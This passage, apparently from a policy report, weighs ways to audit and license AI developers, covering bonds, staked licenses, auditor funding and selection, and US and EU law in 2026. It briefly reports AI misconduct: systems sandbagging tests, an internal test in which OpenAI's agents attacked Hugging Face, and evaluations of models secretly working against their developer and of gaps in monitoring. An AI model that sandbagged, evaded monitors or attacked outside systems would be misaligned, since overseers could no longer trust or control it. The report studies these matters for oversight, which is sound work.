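Setting the same terms for every developer can drive out developers that regulators would want to keep. *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a 2026 opinion piece by Fryer, describes companies that dropped hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, even though the algorithms gave more meritocratic results than human judgment alone. Fryer was working with these companies and gives no figures, so the evidence is anecdotal. He attributes the problem to asymmetric information, in which companies know more than regulators and act accordingly.

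A regulator could offer developers a choice of regulatory tracks and infer something about their ability from what they choose. For example, a developer could either open its systems to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter rules, or keep them closed and accept full liability for any damage. A developer that can't enforce its controls would avoid the auditor, and the liability should then deter it from deploying. But because of the judgment-proof problem, an unable developer with assets of 20 would choose liability and deploy anyway, so the second track also needs a bond.

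A safer second track is to let developers release a weaker product. Suppose a developer can either release the full model and face random audits, or release a weaker version that is safe without the control in question and isn't audited. The full release is worth 10 to the developer and the weaker version is worth 3. A developer that can't enforce the control now gives up a guaranteed 3 if it chooses the full release, so a lower chance of an audit is enough to deter it. With a fine of 40, the regulator needs to audit just over 14% of full releases instead of 20%. Society's payoff rises from 8.64 to about 8.75 per developer, plus whatever good the weaker versions do.

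This also means a developer loses less by being honest, because a company that admits it can't check its users' nationality can still sell a weaker version. But the weaker version must not be too attractive. If it were worth 9.5, able developers might also choose it to avoid an audit, and society would lose the full releases.

### Licenses that depend on test results

A developer loses a bond only after something has gone wrong. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* describes a scheme in which a provider instead stakes money on test results. The provider pays an entry fee, C, and chooses a license that caps what it may earn. The cap depends on the system's test results and is at most R.

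The scheme has to ensure that no noncompliant provider can expect to earn back its fee under any license on offer, and that every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one license.

The conditions are easy to check for a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the license is worth 10 after a pass and nothing after a failure, and the test has the same error rates as the imperfect audit in the running example. Before the fee, an able developer expects to earn 9 and an unable one 1, so with any fee between 1 and 9, only the able developer expects to gain by paying it.

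Even a poor test can get developers to reveal their ability. If able developers pass 60% of the time and unable ones 50%, a fee between 5 and 6 would still attract only the able ones. But 40% of the able developers that enter would fail and lose their licenses, so society would lose much of the benefit of attracting them.

The provider can also make a series of bets on its own system. Suppose a control must block more than 95% of forbidden requests. The provider's stake starts at C, grows by 5% each time the control blocks a test request, and shrinks by 95% each time the control lets one through. If the true blocking rate is 95%, the stake stays the same on average. At 99%, it grows by an average of 4% per test, reaching about seven times C after 50 tests if it doesn't reach the limit R. At 90%, it falls to an average of less than a tenth of C over the same number of tests. The final stake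 determines how much the license allows the provider to earn. The provider can make smaller bets if it fears an unlucky failure.

The paper tests a related license on two image classifiers that tell land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on the background, for example by treating a bird over water as a water bird, and the regulator wanted to exclude it. The license fee was 15, and a license could be worth at most 250. As test results accumulated, the value of the better classifier's license grew to the maximum, while the other's never recovered the fee.

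### Rules that a license can't enforce

The paper's main theorem is that such licenses can enforce a rule with perfect separation only if the set of noncompliant behaviors is closed and convex, which the paper calls a *credal set*. Convex means that any random mixture of noncompliant behaviors is also noncompliant, and closed means, roughly, that borderline cases count as noncompliant.

Mixtures matter because a developer can sometimes comply with a rule by combining systems that each break it. Suppose a rule requires a developer to stop more than 85% of unauthorized users on its app and more than 85% on its programming interface. System X stops 100% on the app and 80% on the interface, while System Y stops 80% on the app and 100% on the interface. Neither system complies, but a developer that sends each user to X or Y with equal probability stops 90% on both routes, so it does comply.

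Any license that is unprofitable for both X and Y is also unprofitable for the mixture, because the mixture's expected earnings are the average of theirs. The regulator therefore can't exclude X and Y without also excluding a developer that follows the rule. Conversely, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of licenses exists if the noncompliant set is closed and convex.

This is an obstacle for safety rules because they often require a developer to pass every item on a checklist. The regulator can treat all mixtures as noncompliant, which shuts out some compliant developers. Or it can set a requirement for the weighted average across routes, but then a developer can offset a serious gap on one route by doing well on another. For access controls, the first option is usually safer, since unauthorized users will look for the weakest route.

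The scheme is also limited by its assumption that providers maximize their expected profit. The paper warns that shifting the burden of proof onto providers may favor large incumbents. The scheme relies on tests of a service's outputs, which would show little about, for example, whether a developer can keep its own engineers away from a model.

### Proving ability by demonstration

A developer may be able to prove that it can enforce a control by enforcing it in front of the regulator. The theory behind this comes from *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which studies how much freedom to give an AI system whose capabilities and goals are unknown. In the paper's model, a system can hide a capability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. A pass is therefore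 hard evidence of capability, while a failure could mean either inability or concealment.

The agents in this model are AI systems. Extending the model to developers is valid only if a developer can't rig the demonstration.

If it can't, the regulator can approve developers that demonstrate the control and block the rest. If the demonstration lowers an able developer's payoff by 1, it is still worthwhile because approval adds 10. An unable developer can't demonstrate the control. The regulator doesn't need to impose a fine. It also doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because once every able developer has come forward, it wants to approve those that succeeded and block those that didn't try.

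Bergemann and colleagues also show how a regulator could discourage developers from revealing their ability. In their sandbagging example, the designer limits what an AI system may do according to its test score. Systems reveal their full capability only if a higher score never brings a tighter limit. If more capable systems are better aligned with the designer's goals, the designer can meet this condition without giving anything up, because it already wants to give them more freedom. If they are worse aligned, the designer would like to restrict the high scorers, but they would respond by scoring low. The best it can do then is set the same limit for every system, which makes the test useless.

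Proving an ability must not leave developers worse off. Suppose a company shows that it can sort users by nationality, and the government responds by ordering it to exclude foreigners from products it could previously sell to anyone. Other companies will then have a reason to avoid building such a check, or to keep quiet about one they already have.

In the June 2026 access case, Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5. Although nobody had planned it as a demonstration, this showed that Anthropic could shut down access to a model it hosted. It did not show that Anthropic could exclude only some users.

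The main danger is that a developer will stage the demonstration. To demonstrate a nationality check, a company could have 50 employees inspect every new account by hand for a week, then send them back to their normal jobs. If this costs 3 and always works, a developer that can't enforce the check gains 7 by staging it. To make staging harder, the regulator can choose the task itself and give no warning. It might name a country one morning and ask the developer to block all of that country's citizens from every route to the model within an hour. Even then, success proves only that the developer could do it that day.

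Some abilities are also much easier to demonstrate than others. A developer can show that it can shut a model down or trace a request to a user, but it can't show in one session that no attacker will ever get past its safeguards, because the attacks that matter may be ones nobody tried. A successful demonstration of those safeguards is closer to an ordinary test, which a developer with inadequate safeguards can sometimes pass.

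### Limited release as a test

The regulator can also let a few people use the model and see whether the controls hold. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend this as a first stage, after which the regulator decides whether to allow full release. Financial regulators have used a similar approach since 2015, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies test products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted it.

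In the model, the chance of learning how harmful a system is depends on how many people use it during the test. The regulator adds users until the extra chance of learning this is no longer worth the extra harm. Suppose the chance equals the square root of the share of people included, so that only a release to everyone is certain to settle the question. If the expected future gain from knowing the answer is 40% of the expected harm from a full-scale test, the best test includes 4% of people and has a 20% chance of finding the answer. If the gain equals the harm, the best test includes 25% of people and has a 50% chance.

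Small tests do well in these numbers because the square-root rule assumes that the first few users reveal the most. That is plausible for common faults. If a sign-up page accepts any passport, a few hundred users may be enough to expose the problem. A small test may reveal much less about rare faults. Suppose the 30% chance of a visible failure at an unable developer is spread evenly over all use of the model. A release with 1% of the normal use would then expose a failure only about 0.4% of the time, whereas the square-root rule gives a 10% chance of learning the answer. Even half of the normal use would expose a failure only 16% of the time, so a trial with no visible failure would hardly change the regulator's prior.

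The choice of users also affects what the regulator can learn. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks. Such a release can reveal a lot about what a model can do, but selected partners have little reason to attack the safeguards or share their accounts. Their good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the developer could control access by the general public.

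Limited release doesn't help if the harm is irreversible, because whatever the regulator learns from a test comes too late. In that version of the model, the regulator should either approve the system or forbid it.

### Developers that don't know their own ability

Bonds, menus and staked licenses all rely on the developer's choices, which depend on what it believes about its own ability. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* derives its results for providers that are certain of their own type. A developer that wrongly believes it can enforce its controls will post the bond, choose the track for able developers and bet on passing the tests.

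A developer that gives itself a probability *q* of being able to enforce its safety controls expects to lose its bond with probability 0.02*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*). With a bond of 100, it applies if this probability is below 10%, which means that *q* is above about 0.71. Raising the bond to 400 keeps out every developer that is less than about 98% confident, including able developers that are 95% sure of themselves. A developer that admits to some doubt may well be more careful than one that has none.

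A bond gives a developer a reason to check whether it can enforce its controls. With a bond of 100, an able developer expects to gain 8 from applying and an unable one expects to lose 20. For a developer that is 90% confident it is able, a perfect check is worth 0.10 × 20 = 2, the same as the cost of an audit in the running example. A developer that is 98% confident would pay only 0.4, so it probably wouldn't check. The bond therefore has the least effect on the behavior of unable developers that are most confident they are able.

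This matters more when such mistakes are common. Suppose that, as before, 90% of developers can enforce their controls, and that a share *m* of the rest sincerely but wrongly believe they can. Ignoring the cost of tying up the money, a bond without audits is then worth 9 − 9*m* per developer to society. Auditing every applicant is better once *m* exceeds about 0.20, which is also the point at which random audits stop being worthwhile.

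Limited releases and demonstrations can still help, because they produce evidence that neither side had before. Guerreiro and colleagues say their own policy is meant to inform both the regulator and the developer, rather than to sort developers by type. A developer that tries to cut off access for one country's citizens and fails learns that its controls are inadequate. An audit can provide similar evidence about controls that are hard to demonstrate and faults too rare to appear in a small release. If the auditor finds a cloud reseller that never checks nationality, the developer can close that route before the model goes on sale.

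## Deciding who pays, who chooses the auditor and what powers are needed

An auditor who finds a gap in a developer's controls has to be willing to report it, and the regulator has to be able to act on the report. Both depend largely on who pays for the audit, who chooses the auditor and who controls the release of the findings.

One company often decides who pays for an audit, who conducts it and what powers the auditor has, but these are separate decisions. A drug company pays fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of its trial results, but it can't choose its reviewers. Who approves publication is another separate decision. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

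### Who should pay

In the running example an audit costs 2, whoever pays. Charging the developer instead of taxpayers changes the total cost to society only if it also changes how many audits take place or how honest the auditors are.

An auditor's honesty can be worth more than the audit costs. For a developer with a prior of 0.85, the imperfect audit has a net value of 4.3. If the auditor wants to please the developer and the false pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the net value drops to 1.6. That loss of 2.7 is more than the cost of the audit, so a government that let developers hire friendly auditors to save money would lose more than it saved.

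| Who pays | Who gains from a lenient result | Who bears the cost of a needless audit |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | The developer, and any officials who want the launch to go ahead | Taxpayers |
| Developers, through a common pool | The developer, but not an auditor that the pool's managers choose | All the developers that pay in |
| The audited developer, directly | The developer, and an auditor that hopes for repeat business | That developer |
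| An insurer | The developer, and the insurer too if a disaster would cost more than it could pay | The insurer at first, then the developer through its premium |

Whoever pays, the audited developer also bears the cost of any delay.

The argument for public funding is that when an audit stops a developer that can't enforce its controls from deploying, most of the people it protects are not that developer's customers. Publicly paid auditors can also be independent more easily, because they have no client to please. But governments can cut the funding, especially after several audits in a row find no problems.

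The case for charging developers is that they create the risk and profit from it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds the economist Steven Shavell's argument that companies engaged in a risky activity know the most about the risk but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Making them pay for verification addresses both problems.

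Charging each applicant also deters some of the developers the regulator wants to keep out. Suppose the regulator gives every applicant the imperfect audit and charges the full cost of 2. A developer that knows it can't enforce its controls has a 10% chance of winning an approval worth 10, so it expects to lose 1 and doesn't apply, even without a fine. A developer that can enforce its controls expects to gain 7. If taxpayers paid for the audit, the developer that can't enforce its controls would expect to gain 1 and would apply. An annual levy on all developers has the same weakness, because they pay it whether or not they apply for approval.

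However, a flat charge of 2 also keeps out able developers that value approval at less than about 2.2. A small company with a modest product could easily be in that position, which is a reason to scale the charge to the size of the deployment.

A regulator that doesn't pay for audits will tend to order too many, because an official who would be blamed for a disaster has little reason to skip one. If the regulator pays for audits from its own budget, it may order too few. One solution is to charge developers but make the regulator publish the estimated value of each audit it orders.

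### Who should choose the auditor

Letting developers choose their auditors makes a pass less reliable, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer can hire three auditors in turn and show the regulator only the best result. If each auditor has a false pass rate of 0.1 and their errors are independent, a developer that can't enforce its controls has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass. The bottom of the audit window then rises from 0.61 to about 0.77, even counting the cost of only one audit. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every audit before it begins.

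Kalkar and colleagues propose giving developers no choice of auditor. Audits would be done by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. A public or nonprofit body would license the IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would pay the IVOs and assign them to companies.

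IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and what evidence they would need. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough, and could rotate the work among qualified IVOs. The administrator would pay for completed stages, never for a particular result. A company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat audits, which neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto.

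The precedents for this are only partial. US public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but those fees fund the supervision of auditors, whom the companies still hire. Drug companies' fees pay for government reviewers. The closest match for a single case may be the UK's "skilled person" review, in which the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to examine a firm and make the firm pay. A company can also set up a trust voluntarily, as Meta did with $130 million for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but that board still depends on Meta to top up the money.

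A neutral administrator can't do much about the small number of qualified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that AI evaluators and developers' employees often share social networks and hold similar views about the nature of AI risks. Even an honest auditor has a reason to be agreeable if they expect to apply for a job at the developer next year, and two auditors with the same training may overlook the same gap.

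### Paying auditors to be vigilant

How an auditor is paid also affects how thoroughly it investigates. Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators that check AI companies on its behalf.

In the model, a private regulator can either invest in good tools and staff, which costs it 1 and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save the money and catch nobody. The companies compete to be first with a new AI capability. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how safe to be. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The simulation has 50 regulators and 50 companies, which gradually copy the strategies that earn more.

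Under the first scheme, a bounty, the government pays the regulator only for catching an unsafe company. But once a regulator invests, the companies it oversees start working safely, so it has nobody to catch. It ends up with −1, while a regulator that didn't invest gets 0. Raising the bounty doesn't help. In the long run, no regulator in the simulation invests, and companies behave as if there were no regulators.

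Under the second scheme, which the paper calls a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator and takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator that invests keeps the money and earns 0.2 after its costs, while one that doesn't invest lets unsafe companies through and ends up with nothing. The payment therefore only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well.

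Even then, some regulators don't invest. If companies get into the habit of working safely whatever the regulator does, a regulator that doesn't invest earns 1.2 instead of 0.2. Regulators then become complacent, and unsafe companies return.

The scheme can also lead to overregulation, which in the model means slowing companies down when society would rather they took the risk. This happens when the risk of disaster is fairly low and skipping safety work makes development much faster. Higher payments make overregulation worse, because regulators keep investing where they can't deter anyone and punish companies that society would prefer to leave alone. Too high a detection rate also makes it worse. In the main simulations, catching about 60% of unsafe companies brings their behavior closest to what society wants.

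In one of the paper's examples, with a risk of disaster of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed, the scheme mostly overregulates. This is because, in the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When the model adds harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, the scheme does much better. That version is more relevant to the catastrophic risks covered by frontier developers' safety frameworks.

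Bova and colleagues also simulate a government that does the checking itself, with the same detection rate as private regulators. It deters every unsafe company where society wants safety, but elsewhere it overregulates far more than they do. Unlike private regulators, the government keeps checking even where checking is unprofitable.

In this model, every company can work safely if it chooses to. A developer that can't enforce its controls doesn't have that choice, at least not by its launch date. Deterrence therefore works only if the developer can still fix the controls or decide not to apply. If it can, the warning against bounties applies here too.

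Taking back the payment requires the government to discover what the auditor missed. For a control whose failures have no obvious victim, such as a nationality check, the government would have to repeat some of the audits. The scheme also penalizes false passes but not false failures, so a cautious auditor will fail any developer it is unsure about. When developers with a prior of 0.85 go through the imperfect audit, about 2% of the passes and 39% of the failures are wrong. An auditor should therefore also lose some of its pay when a second audit overturns a failure.

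### Whether developers should hire their own referees

The private regulators in this model come from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. Officials know less about AI than the companies do, and government rules can go out of date quickly. Private regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to find better and cheaper ways of checking.

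Verifiers hired by developers also have a reason to be lenient with them. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to another agency if one refused a top rating. Weil thinks competition between verifiers would lower standards rather than raise them.

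This is hard to fix with penalties alone. Suppose that failing a client costs an auditor future work worth 1, and that one false pass in ten is discovered. The auditor does better by being honest only if a discovered false pass costs it more than 10, five times its fee in the running example. Taking back the fee when a false pass is discovered would cost the auditor only 0.2 on average. Banning payment that depends on the result doesn't solve the problem either, because the next contract can still depend on the result. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have made matters worse by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct.

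Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the government can revoke the license of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that this takes a public body expert enough to second-guess the verifiers, and a government that had one would have much less need for private verifiers. This objection is strong if the public body has to recheck every audit, but it could recheck a random sample, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. Repeating one audit in ten takes far fewer experts than doing all ten.

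A better reply is that auditors could compete for contracts from a common fund instead of from the developers they audit. They would then win work by finding faults reliably. This would keep most of what Hadfield and Clark wanted from a market and remove the conflict of interest that worries Weil.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the damage. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. AI can harm people who never bought it, so customers put less pressure on developers to pay for rigorous tests.

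Insurance works less well for catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose the expected loss of 90 comes from a 1% chance of damage worth 9,000, and the insurer has only 900 to pay claims with. Its expected payout for a developer that can't enforce its controls is then 9, not 90. If the insurer starts out 85% confident that a developer can enforce them, the expected claim is 1.35, which is less than the cost of an audit. The insurer would do better to add 1.35 to the premium and skip the audit, even though society would gain from one.

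Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as US nuclear operators must. For moderate harms, insurers look like good judges of whether a developer can enforce its controls, but the regulator would still need its own auditors for the worst harms.

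These markets might also examine the wrong thing. A staff member at Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the IVO model, describes it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* as a crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a company kept its commitments. Like any test of a model, a crash test would have missed Anthropic's trouble with the nationality rule.

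### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Each chose its own evaluators, and the agreements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

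On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a narrow task. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

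The difference matters most for conversations with staff, who often know which controls don't work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to mention an embarrassing gap might well decide not to. Nobody on the four teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent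 organization has sued OpenAI.)

Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are better than those Anthropic gives most evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. It also cites a Reuters report that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could say.

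Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

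For a regulator who wants to know whether a developer can enforce its safety controls, METR's work at Anthropic is the closest to a real audit, since METR can report on the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. OpenAI's program also partly addresses this ability, because it examines whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

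Both programs are voluntary, so the companies can offer less next time. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in their access. A regulator with legal powers wouldn't have to negotiate for access.

### What the law allows in December 2026

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations are useful only if rules require action after a worrying result, and that no such rules exist. The first claim is slightly too strong, because a developer may fix a gap once someone points it out. But an audit's value to a regulator does depend on whether the regulator can act on the result. The regulator needs the power to delay a release until the audit is finished, or the developer can launch first. It also needs the power to appoint the auditor, compel access to staff and records, and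 read the full report, including anything the company keeps out of the public version.

No AI law in force in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois gives a regulator all of this. The US government did stop Fable 5 in June 2026, but it used export controls, which are not a system for auditing developers.

The EU comes closest. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. A 60-member scientific panel, appointed in June 2026, can prompt an investigation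 by issuing an alert about a specific risk.

The Act has no approval step, so a provider can release a model before anyone at the Commission has examined it. The Commission's power to evaluate also covers only the model. It can request documents about the company's procedures, but that is a weak way to find out whether they work. The developer doesn't choose the examiner, though TNW notes that the rules leave open who pays for the computing.

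California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The California Governor's Office (2025) lists its other main parts as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce. The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This would cover a company that knowingly exaggerates its ability to enforce its controls, but not one that is honestly mistaken. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so nobody has to pay for one, and it gives the state no power to stop a release. The same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

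Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until January 1, 2028 to develop a system for designating IVOs. It defines an audit as covering a developer's "internal controls, processes, or systems", which is close to what a regulator would want to examine. But developers don't have to hire an IVO before deploying a model, and the state can't use the law to block a deployment. The law doesn't stop a company from choosing its auditor, and the company may pay the IVO at market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The signed law only makes an audit relevant evidence in court, without the liability shield for certified developers in the earlier version that Weil criticized.

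Illinois goes further with SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues report requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. It is the first of these state laws to require an outside check, but the audits are not tied to model releases. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so most releases would fall between audits. This is less of a problem for assessing a developer's ability to enforce its controls than for assessing its models, because staff and procedures change more slowly. However, a new control could still be deployed before an auditor had examined it.

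Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Weil says developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised version alongside two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have no fixed standard that a developer's controls must meet.

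The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which is the power an audit before deployment needs most. Whether it led to audits of developers' ability to enforce their safety controls would depend on what the regulator asked applicants to prove. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers wouldn't choose these evaluators, who would be well placed to see whether controls work in practice. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

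### Models that never leave the company

A power to stop releases does not cover a model that a developer uses only in-house. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule requiring approval before sale would not have applied.

The existing laws are weakest on internal use. The EU's powers mostly depend on a provider putting its model on the market, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. California and New York require summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that regulators have no independent way to check them. The Illinois audits cover the developer rather than a particular release, so they could in principle include internal use, but they take place only once a year.

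This also makes blocking less effective. Suppose 20 of the expected loss of 90 comes from an unable developer's use of the model inside the company, and the rest from its release. If a regulator can stop only the release, blocking a developer that is equally likely to be able or unable leaves society with an expected loss of 10 instead of zero, which is as much as it would gain from an able developer's deployment.

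To prevent that loss, the regulator would need the power to audit a developer before it begins large-scale internal use of a powerful new model. This would be harder to enforce than a rule about sales, because internal use, unlike a launch, isn't public. Developers would have to report when such use begins, and the regulator would need inspectors or whistleblowers to reveal any failure to report.

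## Carrying out the audit

A regulator that orders an audit must also tell the auditor what to check. Whether a developer can enforce its safety controls is too broad a question to test directly, so the auditor should go one by one through the promises that the deployment depends on.

Suppose a developer has promised to "withdraw a model promptly if it proves dangerous". Keeping this promise can matter a lot, because the expected loss is much smaller if the developer can stop the harm early.

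### Turning the promise into a claim that could be false

It would be almost impossible to show that the developer had broken this promise. The developer could take three weeks to withdraw a model and call that prompt, or keep selling it and say that nobody had proved it dangerous. Published frameworks contain similar wording. Homewood and colleagues point to a 2025 Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on safeguards, which does not commit it to anything. They suggest using if-then commitments instead, where a stated event triggers a stated response.

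*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting models that are already in use, gives a suitable event: clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. With a deadline and a definite end state, the promise becomes:

Within four hours of the company receiving such evidence, no outside customer can use the model by any route.

The time limit starts when the evidence arrives, because otherwise a report could sit unread for a week without the developer breaking its promise. "Any route" includes access through cloud companies that resell it. The auditor and the developer also have to agree on what counts as clear evidence, such as a report signed by an outside biosecurity expert.

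The regulator should have final approval of the developer's deadlines for acting, since a developer that needs a day would otherwise promise to act within three days. Timing the developer's response won't determine whether four hours, for example, is fast enough.

### What the developer has to notice, decide and do

Safety engineers have a method for listing what must go right. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI systems. They treat safety as a control loop, in which a sensor detects what is happening, a controller decides how to respond, and an actuator carries out the decision. Each part adds some delay. The method also fits a company that has to withdraw a model:

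- Notice: the evidence might come from the company's own monitoring, a customer, a journalist or a government laboratory. Someone has to be watching each of these channels, recognize a serious report and pass it on.
- Decide: a person with the authority to withdraw the model has to be reachable at any hour, or a deputy has to be able to act alone.
- Do: engineers have to be able to cut off every route, including copies of the model that run on a cloud partner's machines.

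*Deployment Corrections* recommends settling the chain of command in advance in case top executives are unavailable. A company can also share the authority widely, as Toyota does by letting any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause production. A company will hesitate to switch off a model that an emergency service relies on, so the framework suggests agreeing on fallbacks with customers beforehand, such as an older model or human operators, and writing them into contracts.

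Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can fail even when every part works as designed. Suppose a company promises to cut off access within four hours of an urgent report. The team that reads these reports has two hours to pass them on, executives have two hours to meet, and engineers have one hour to cut off access. The company could still take five hours even if every team met its target. An auditor who checked each team separately would miss this.

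### Choosing the evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern safety. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show whether a control exists. Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs and live tests. The later tiers give more assurance but cost more and expose more confidential information.

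| What has to work | What documents can show | What can show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A list of triggers and reporting channels | How long past reports waited before someone passed them on |
| Decide | A policy naming the decision-maker and deputies | Records of past decisions, and private interviews with the deputies |
| Do | A shutdown procedure and contracts with cloud partners | Logs from past withdrawals, and a live shutdown of a test copy on every route |

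Past decisions are useful evidence because the company had something to lose when it made them. The auditor should ask about withdrawals and about cases where staff raised an alarm but managers left the model on. Old cases can mislead, though, because companies may find it much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use. *Deployment Corrections* notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is better evidence that a company can cut off a popular model, but it is weak evidence that a company would notice a problem or decide to withdraw the model, because the government did both.

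Staffing is easy to check with arithmetic. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people after allowing for holidays and illness. If keeping the promise requires both an analyst to read reports and an engineer to shut off the model, the company needs about ten trained people, or a smaller number who reliably answer the phone at night. A company with only three has probably not planned for weekends.

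The auditor should also test what the developer's monitoring covers instead of relying on the developer's account. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found coverage gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Getting access

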